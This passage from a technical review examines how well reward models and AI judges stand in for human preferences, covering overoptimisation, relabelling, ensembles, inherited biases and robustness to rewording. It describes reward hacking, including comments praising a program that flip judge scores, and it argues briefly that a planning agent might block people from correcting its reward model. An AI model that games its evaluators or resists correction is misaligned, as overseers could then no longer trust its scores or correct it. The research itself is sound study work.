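Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, checked how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served once as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

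More accurate proxies usually gave better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. However, proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different gains.

If errors were independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine how much the gold score rises for each point of proxy score. For an accuracy of a, the rise would be

sin²(π(a − ½)),

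with both scores on the same scale. An accuracy of 75% gives half a point and an accuracy of 90% gives about 0.9. Wen and colleagues found cases that departed from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. They suggest that forms of Goodhart's law other than the regressional kind were at work, though scores that aren't normally distributed could explain some of the departures.

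How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on which answers the test compared. For reinforcement learning, it predicted best when the test compared very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-N, comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better. Wen and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning pushes the policy further, which makes the policy depend more on how the proxy ranks the best answers.

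*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead, because training uses the reward model only on the policy's own outputs. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in building the test from answers by the policy's starting model instead. Such a test still leaves out most of the answers that matter, because the policy's outputs change during training.

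Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case in which the more accurate type of reward model usually produced worse policies. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" judges gave just the verdict. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit votes on stories and agreed with those votes on 79% of the test pairs. It then labelled pairs of Reddit stories to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

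Thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both types to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and direct preference optimisation made the chosen story more likely. The gold model then compared stories from different policies, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 126 points to winning about 67% of comparisons.

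| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of answer-only over thinking at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the comparisons between stories, but not how much the results would change if training were repeated.

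Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a thinking judge. A 4-billion-parameter judge that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained better policies than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

In one run, the policy's rating from the proxy, a thinking judge, rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the direction of change is comparable. A drop of 301 points means that the gold model would rate the earlier policy's story higher about 85% of the time. However, the gold rating fluctuated a lot, and was 577 at step 450.

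The cause of the reversal is unclear. Raychev and colleagues trained the thinking judges differently from the answer-only judges, so reasoning was not the only difference between them. The thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final verdict, so they may have learned reasoning that worked on Reddit stories but failed on the policy's stories. That would fit the separate-function picture, but Raychev and colleagues did not directly measure each judge's accuracy on the policy's stories. The answer-only judges may also have had an advantage because the gold model was itself an answer-only judge.

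Other results from the same experiments favour more optimisation. With an answer-only judge, weakening the pull towards the starting policy from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Larger judges also helped, even when larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak from 1,488 to 1,719. A policy can therefore still improve a great deal by optimising a proxy that has a fatal flaw somewhere.

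### Whether new labels solve the problem

If developers keep collecting labels as the policy changes and training the reward model on them, the reward model may only need to be accurate on outputs slightly different from those it has been trained on.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this would help. Suppose developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

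R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, a single round gives a gold score of 3.1 and four rounds give 7.3. The improvement comes entirely from the β term, so relabelling does not reduce the errors that slow the gain from the beginning. The formula must be wrong for large k, since it implies unlimited improvement from dividing the same distance into ever smaller steps.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxies of 70 or 160 million. In each round, they used the gold model to choose between new answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and optimised the policy again. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained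 after the fourth.

Combining the labels from every round worked best, but it also gave the final proxy four times as much data as the first. Training each proxy on only the newest labels is a fairer test of where labels should come from, because the final proxy then had about as many labels as the first, but on outputs of an optimised policy. The gold score collapsed in the first round once the KL passed about 200, but with only the newest labels it stayed positive in the fourth. This supports the separate-function picture, since labelling new outputs prevented a collapse without giving the proxy more labels.

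Relabelling seems to move the boundary of the region where the proxy is reliable, but not remove it. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged at high KL, though more slowly after the first. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a policy that had already overoptimised, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with a new proxy.

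Collecting fresh labels during training can greatly reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and the policy as each batch of choices arrived, and with fewer than 20,000 labels they matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their method also estimated the reward model's uncertainty and chose informative comparisons, so fresh labels don't account for all of the reduction. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million labels to match a billion used in the ordinary way. Needing far fewer labels needn't imply a large gain in quality. If gains grew in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of labels, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels would raise them by only about 11%, so a slightly better method could make most of the labels unnecessary.

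Training a reward model on known exploits may not protect it from new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on counselling and creative writing, and used separate benchmarks in place of a gold model. When they optimised it against the reward model alone, the reward score rose throughout, but the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay".

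To counter reward hacking, Baldo and colleagues had another language model read samples every five steps and write a penalty for each habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. With these penalties, the counselling benchmark ended at 3.80 and the writing benchmark at 60.5, both above the best scores without them. They also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but optimising the new version still led to reward hacking. Corrections during training therefore helped more than a better reward model that stayed fixed.

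All these methods depend on seeing a bad output before it does serious harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that learns by trial and error, because a habit like opening with "Okay" spreads gradually and does little harm in a few hundred sample replies. An agent that can plan is a harder case, because it might use its knowledge of the world to find a plan that the reward model would score very highly, without having tried anything similar. If carrying out the plan once is disastrous, labelling it afterwards is too late. The agent might also foresee that people will correct the reward model, and prevent this because the correction would lead to outcomes that the current reward model scores poorly.

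This argument applies even if people always label correctly, because their labels are too expensive to use for every decision. It assumes that the agent pursues a high score from the reward model and that nobody reviews its plans before it acts. Where those assumptions hold, the reward model has to score an unfamiliar outcome correctly the first time, or at least detect that it is unfamiliar and give it a low score. Detection should be easier than accurate scoring, but an agent penalised for everything unfamiliar would also avoid good changes. None of the experiments with gold models tests this case, because the policies learned from outputs that they had already produced and that the proxy had already scored.

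### How well a gold model stands in for people

A gold model is also trained on limited preference data, and the results can't reveal any weakness it shares with the proxy. If both score a confident tone too highly, the gold score rises as the policy's tone becomes more confident, and the experiment records an improvement. In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues therefore say that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

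The risk is greater when the models are closely related. Gao and colleagues built their gold model, proxies and policies from the same family of language models, as did Raychev and colleagues. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family.

Raychev and colleagues found signs that their gold model had weaknesses. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the best policy trained with an answer-only judge had the same opening line, but the gold model still rated that policy highly. They also asked a different language model to compare stories from the best policies in two settings. It preferred those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, while the leads in the gold ratings would imply about 60. The second judge used different instructions and belonged to the same model family, so this doesn't show which judge was right, but much of the apparent advantage of answer-only training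 may depend on the choice of gold model.

The experiments also cover a limited range of optimisation. Those using best-of-N stop at a KL of about 8 or 10, where the starting model would still write the chosen answers at least once in tens of thousands of attempts. Reinforcement learning has reached KLs in the hundreds, but mostly with small models. Gao and colleagues add that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

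## Experiments that compare reward models trained on the same data

Researchers can also look for errors without a gold model, by training several reward models on the same comparisons and seeing where their scores differ. Models that give different scores can't all equal the intended objective V. If one model scores answer a 3 points above answer b and another scores it 1 point above, on the same scale, then at least one of them is wrong by 1 point or more. Disagreement therefore sets a lower limit on the larger error, but models that agree may still share an error of any size.

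### How much error averaging can remove

Suppose n reward models each have an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

However many models the developer trains, the variance never falls below ρσ². The table gives the results for ten models.

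| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average error | Equivalent number of independent models | Average spread of the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28σ² | 3.6 | 0.72σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.55σ² | 1.8 | 0.45σ² |

The last column is the variance of the ten scores around their own average, which is the only disagreement a developer can see. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 nearly doubles the variance of the average error but reduces the visible disagreement by more than a third, so a developer who used disagreement to measure uncertainty would trust the worse ensemble more.

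Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no method that uses only the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Each score is the intended value V plus that model's error, so adding any function h to V and subtracting it from every model's error leaves the scores unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether h is something people want or a mistake that every model makes. For example, if ten models all give an extra point to answers in list form, only outside evidence, such as new human labels, can show whether people like lists.

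Afrin and Shihab also bound how much selection causes the chosen answer to be overrated. If the error averaged across models has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For K = 1,000 and errors with standard deviation σ = 1, the bound is 3.7 for a single model. Averaging ten models lowers it to 1.2 if their errors are independent, but only to 2.8 if the errors have correlation ρ = 0.5.

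*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate of convergence for ensembles whose members are drawn from a distribution of training runs. As the ensemble grows, its average score approaches the mean score across that distribution. Even independent runs can share errors, so any gap between that mean and V remains.

### Equal accuracy, different favourites

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models disagree when they learn from the same human preferences. They pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preferences with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

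The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models scored the same 64 summaries of a post, they ranked the same one highest only 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't. Random choice would give 1.6%. The preference data therefore underspecified the reward function, since models trained on the same data could be about equally accurate and still rank different summaries highest.

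Requiring reward models to choose the same favourite is a strict test of agreement, because several of the 64 summaries may be almost equally good. The scores that other models give the first model's choice are more informative. The table shows how far the chosen summary's score exceeds the average score of an unselected summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Gain according to the model that chose | Gain according to models with the same pretraining | Gain according to models with different pretraining |
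|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the gap between the first and last columns doesn't disappear with larger reward models. It widens as the number of summaries grows, but models with different pretraining confirm about 76% of the gain in every row. Normally distributed noise would produce a constant share like this, so these results fit the noise picture as far as best-of-64. (Some of the confirmed gain may still be an error that all the models share.)

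Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five summaries from the policy at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. The correlation between the rankings fell over training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining. The separate-function picture predicts this, but the correlation may also have fallen because reinforcement learning often makes a policy's answers more alike, so errors of the same size change more of the rankings.

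More recent reward models can also depend on the seed in some respects and not others. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), scores across five seeds varied by about 0.011 overall on a standard benchmark, but by 0.072 on a part that tests subtle differences between answers.

### Ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't end it

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models in groups of five and evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five such models raised this to 87.3% if the models differed only in fine-tuning seed and to 90.0% if they differed in pretraining seed.

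Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The table shows the average score the larger model gave to summaries by policies trained against the smallest reward models (220 million parameters).

| KL penalty β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score in every column, but the drop was about a third as large with five pretraining seeds as with a single model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score rose instead, and the two kinds of ensemble did almost equally well. The larger model may have scored the policies too high, since it was trained on the same preferences. Evaluation with a different language model, which was not trained on those preferences, showed more cases in which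 further optimisation made the policy worse.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, an earlier paper, concluded more optimistically that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling, even when their members differ only in fine-tuning seed. The researchers took their labels from a gold model and, in some experiments, deliberately reversed a quarter of them. With those noisy labels, averaging the scores of five reward models still led to overoptimisation, but using the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement did not. Under reinforcement learning, the latter two methods also needed a KL penalty, but only a twentieth as strong as the one a single reward model needed. The source of the labels may explain part of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' results, because people can make the same mistake consistently, while random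 reversals don't favour any particular kind of response.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that their ensembles failed to prevent:

- Dialogue policies learned to answer in lists.
- Policies trained on summary quality wrote longer summaries.
- The same policies copied longer passages from the original post.
- Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries.
- Their summaries also contained fewer numbers.

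Lists made up about 8% of both the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected, so the labels showed no preference for lists. Yet about half of the answers from the policy trained on the ensemble were lists. Three of the ensemble's five reward models, each used alone for training, led to a similar proportion. By contrast, people did slightly prefer longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference until the summaries were twice as long.

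More varied evaluators don't guarantee safety either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four language models assigned to "Yes" when evaluating a solution to a maths problem. The four came from different families, though one was the policy itself. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Accuracy was measured against known answers, so the fall was in V itself rather than in another model's estimate of it.

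Afrin and Shihab measured the benefit of averaging on similar problems. They used five existing reward models to choose the best of 32 solutions written by a small language model. The average of all five chose a correct solution 10% of the time, compared with about 7% for the models used alone. Averaging reduced overrating more clearly than it improved accuracy, and more elaborate ways of weighting the models did not reliably beat a plain average. Only about 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, so the result may not carry over to stronger language models.

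### Ten heads on one frozen base

Training many complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have the models share most of one network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers (heads), each producing its own score. This also reduced overoptimisation compared with using a single score.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much ten heads on the same reward model disagree. They partly trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, added nine more heads, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten heads. On four benchmark data sets, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. If two answers' scores differed by 2 points, that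 would correspond to an 88% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one.

Banerjee and colleagues found that the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied considerably, so a shift in the zero point can't be the only reason the scores varied. They didn't rule out a difference in scale, because a head that doubles every score would also change these differences without changing any ranking.

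Reward heads that share a frozen base network can make the same errors, and an ensemble can't detect those errors from disagreement between the heads. The network turns each answer into a list of 2,048 numbers, and each head computes a weighted sum of them. If two answers produce the same list, each of the ten heads must give both answers the same score. No head can penalise an invented statistic if the list doesn't encode that it is invented. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining remained too similar even when the whole network was fine-tuned.

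The measurement may also exaggerate disagreement. With the base frozen, the training loss is convex in each head's weights, so heads trained for long enough should make nearly the same predictions on the training data. Banerjee and colleagues trained the heads for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by at most about 0.02 in total. Random starting weights are often about that large, so much of the disagreement may come from differences in the heads' starting weights.

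Disagreement between the heads was useful even as a limited measure of uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies with an ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and 80 with a penalty that was stronger where the heads disagreed. A larger reward model scored 29% of the first group below the starting policy, but only 5% of the second. The two groups' average scores did not differ significantly.

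### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model is built on a language model that learned from far more text than the preference data contain. Scoring the whole vocabulary is one way to find out what survives from that pretraining. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a complete answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and each built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. Because the search is exhaustive, it finds the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens even if no policy would ever write them.

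The same developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based model to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. But both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear more often in the answers that labellers reject. Comparing the two models would show that their top scores differ, but it would not reveal this mistake, because both models make it.

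*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference more carefully, using 54 versions of the question and psychologists' lists of agency and communion words. Agency words concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion words concern relationships (love, family, friendship). On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words. For a Llama-based model, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. When the question asked for the *worst* thing, the preferences reversed, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores regardless of the question. The underlying language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words before any training on preferences.

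To see whether preference data could remove the gap, the researchers trained their own Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller when there was more data, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from the others at the largest amount of data. Another developer's Gemma-based and Llama-based models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that developer's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its biases too.

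The result gives each picture some support. Training on comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers changed the scores of isolated words, so the labels did affect unfamiliar outputs, as the noise picture predicts. But the labels often did not determine those scores, and in those cases the base model did. The researchers also trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, which may have left more of the base model intact than full training would. People disagree about whether love or freedom is greater, so neither ranking is plainly wrong. Developers should still worry that the choice of base model decided the ranking without anyone intending it.

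*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, even after accounting for the preference data. A reward model may therefore overrate the usual style of a policy trained from the same base model.

### How independent different models are

Developers also use language models directly as judges, and several recent studies have measured how often these judges make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by pairing each of five open models with two prompts, and a panel of three leading models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026) studied panels of nine and 21 judges, respectively. The last column of the table shows how many independent judges each panel is equivalent to, calculated with the variance formula.

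| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the second study, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%). If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and still 0.34 for judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues also trained two judges that differed only in random seed. The errors of these two judges had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

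The three leading models had the highest accuracy, at 91–93%, but also the most strongly correlated errors. Part of that correlation may come from errors in the reference labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in a quality measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Suppose three judges are each wrong 4% of the time, independently, and 4% of the reference labels are also wrong. The judges then appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they did this with the open models, which made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels mattered much less.

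A second measure of quality can distinguish between the two explanations if its errors are independent of both the first measure's errors and the judges' errors. Afrin and Shihab show that the covariance between the judges' apparent errors under the two measures then equals the covariance of their true errors. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate AI judge. Two related language models would be a poor choice because their errors may also be correlated.

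## Tests of reward models on unfamiliar inputs

Checking reward models' scores against known answers can reveal errors that all the models share, which comparing the models with one another can't. The simplest such test is to take pairs of responses where the better one is known and measure a reward model's accuracy before and after changing the pairs in some way. The test doesn't involve changing the reward model or training a policy. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

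### Transfer to new languages, problems and tasks

Some of the best evidence that reward models generalise comes from tests across languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained separate reward models on each language and tested them on translations of RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. In all four languages, the models trained on English scored 2.6 to 6 points higher than those trained on the test language. Flaws in the translated training data may explain part of this gap. Hong and colleagues attribute the advantage to the base models, which had already learned these languages and whose internal representations changed least when trained on English.

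Some large differences do not appear in the averages. On Chinese reasoning problems, one English-trained model scored 79.3% and its Chinese-trained counterpart scored 52.6%, but on Chinese chat the Chinese-trained model did better, with 68.7% against 54.7%. Accuracy was also higher in English. ArmoRM, a published reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

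When Hong and colleagues used an English-trained reward model to choose training examples for a chatbot, the chatbot improved in all four languages tested. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) had found similar benefits for summaries and dialogue, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *CroCo* (2026) tested a recent reward model and a recent AI judge in 23 languages other than English, and both outperformed the models in an earlier study.

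Transfer largely fails in languages that are rare in pretraining text. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh et al., 2025) tested two reward models on three data sets translated into Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, which are spoken in India. Across the 24 combinations of model, data set and language, accuracy ranged from 44% to 63% and averaged about 53%. In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. A reward model scored the safe answer clearly higher than the unsafe one in English, but in Bodo it gave the safe answer −3.64 and the unsafe answer −2.45.

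Ghosal and colleagues raised one reward model's accuracy in Santali from 44% to 68% by adding solved examples from related languages such as Hindi. This doesn't prove that the reward model could already judge Santali, because the tool that picks the examples may itself have learned to tell good answers from bad ones. They trained the tool on labelled Santali answers, and it picked different examples for the good and the bad answer.

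Most of the evidence on generalization to harder problems concerns language models that answer questions, not reward models that score answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that training on easy questions gave 70–100% of the benefit of training on hard ones, though possibly less when the gap in difficulty was very large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found much less transfer, both from easy to hard questions and from hard to easy. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains reward models on easy maths problems and uses them to score solutions to hard ones, which relies on easy-to-hard transfer in the reward models.

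The type of model may matter more as problems become less familiar. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared two kinds of value model, which predict the reward that an unfinished solution will eventually earn. One generates text to make its prediction, and the other outputs a number directly. The text-generating model's squared error was slightly smaller than the other model's on familiar maths problems and less than half as large on harder competition problems.

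Results on new tasks vary widely. *SoliReward* (2025), a reward model for generated video, was 78.5% accurate at spotting physical errors and deformed shapes in data similar to its training data and 80.1% accurate on data from other sources, though the second set may have been easier. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trained a reward model to judge a robot's progress from camera images. Rewording the instructions lowered its accuracy by only 0.002. But a model trained only on opening a drawer judged closing one poorly, and it rewarded random movements that deserved almost no reward.

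In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in accuracy. Their reward models trained on maths solutions were 97% accurate on new maths solutions but 51% accurate on chat and code. Those trained on general chat lost less accuracy, dropping from 75% to 62% when tested on maths and code.

### Three ways for accuracy to fall

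An accuracy of 75% can arise in several ways. The reward model may be somewhat unreliable on every pair. It may rank half the pairs correctly and do no better than chance on the rest. Or it may rank three quarters of the pairs correctly and score the worse response much higher in the others. Training a policy on its scores would then push the policy towards those mistakes.

If a reward model's errors are random noise, so that the errors in two answers' scores are independent draws from the same distribution, they are equally likely to favour either answer. The better answer therefore gets the higher score at least half the time, however large the errors are.

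- A gradual loss of accuracy fits the noise picture.
- A fall to 50% fits both pictures, because the noise may have swamped the differences in quality or the score may have nothing to do with quality.
- An accuracy well below 50% rules out independent errors, because the score must depend on something that is more common in the worse answers. This favours the separate-function picture.

The size of the score differences matters too. If a reward model's rankings are no better than chance, they do little harm when the two answers' scores are nearly equal. But if the scores are 3 points apart, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 95% probability that the higher-scoring answer is better. A reward model is well calibrated if answers given a 95% probability of being better are better about 95% of the time.

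LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small reward model trained on English summaries. They translated the original texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and measured the model's accuracy and its calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
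|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Original text | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summary | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model was nearly 7 points less accurate on translated summaries than on English ones. If the calibration error was all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 87% on the English summaries and 86% on the translated ones.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed many, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. The reward model was therefore most overconfident on text that was only slightly unfamiliar. (They caution that the original label may no longer be right for heavily garbled text.)

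Even giving the reward model completely random original texts lowered its accuracy less than expected. This suggests that the model judged summaries largely without checking them against the original texts, which would make it a poor guide to whether a summary is accurate.

### Rewording an answer without changing its quality

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on RewardBench after applying 28 changes that should not affect which answer is better. The table shows the results for one model with 8 billion parameters.

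| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter from 30% of words | 91% | 88% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Swap the formats of right and wrong maths answers | 95% | 73% |
| Replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Add "bad" comments to the right program and "good" ones to the wrong program | 93% | 22% |
| Append the wrong program to the right one, and vice versa | 93% | 15% |

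All three outcomes appear in these tests. Typos and paraphrases cause a gradual loss of accuracy, though a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some. Replacing letters with look-alikes, a change human readers can't see, brings accuracy much closer to chance. The misleading comments cause a reversal, with eight of the ten models scoring below 50%.

The comments don't affect what the code does. When Wu and colleagues added "bad" to both programs, the model in the table stayed at 93%, so the reversal came from the difference between the comments. The model's score evidently depends on both the quality of the code and how the comments describe that quality. These rarely conflict in ordinary code, but a policy could easily learn to add comments praising its own programs.

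How much an answer's wording affects its score can depend on how a developer reads the score from the network. Razin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with *implicit* ones, which direct preference optimisation produces, using the same base models, data and loss for both. An implicit reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much more likely training has made that answer. The score is β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where π is the trained model, ρ is the starting model and β is a scaling constant.

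In one experiment, researchers trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the ordinary models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones fell to 2%.

The reversal happens because probabilities must add up to 1. Training that makes "agree" more likely makes other words that could fill the same place, such as "concur", less likely. Training that makes "disagree" less likely makes words such as "object" more likely. The implicit score can therefore fall for a reworded agreement and rise for a reworded disagreement. An ordinary reward model instead computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

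Identical data produced ordinary reward models that generalised perfectly and implicit ones that got nearly everything backwards, which is a clear case of underspecification. But after training on general chat, the implicit models were 72% accurate on maths and code, against 62% for the ordinary ones.

Training can reduce sensitivity to wording. Wu and colleagues paraphrased the answers in a training set and added a penalty to the loss whenever an answer and its paraphrase got different scores. On chat questions, this cut the average loss of accuracy across all the changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The added training used only paraphrases, yet the reward model also became more robust to the other kinds of change, so some of these errors seem to have a common cause.

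### Length, format and agreement

The maths result in the table shows how a model can score well on a benchmark by using the wrong skill. In RewardBench, every correct maths solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the model's accuracy by 23 points, so some of its original accuracy came from recognising the box. The effect varied across the ten models, and one was unaffected.

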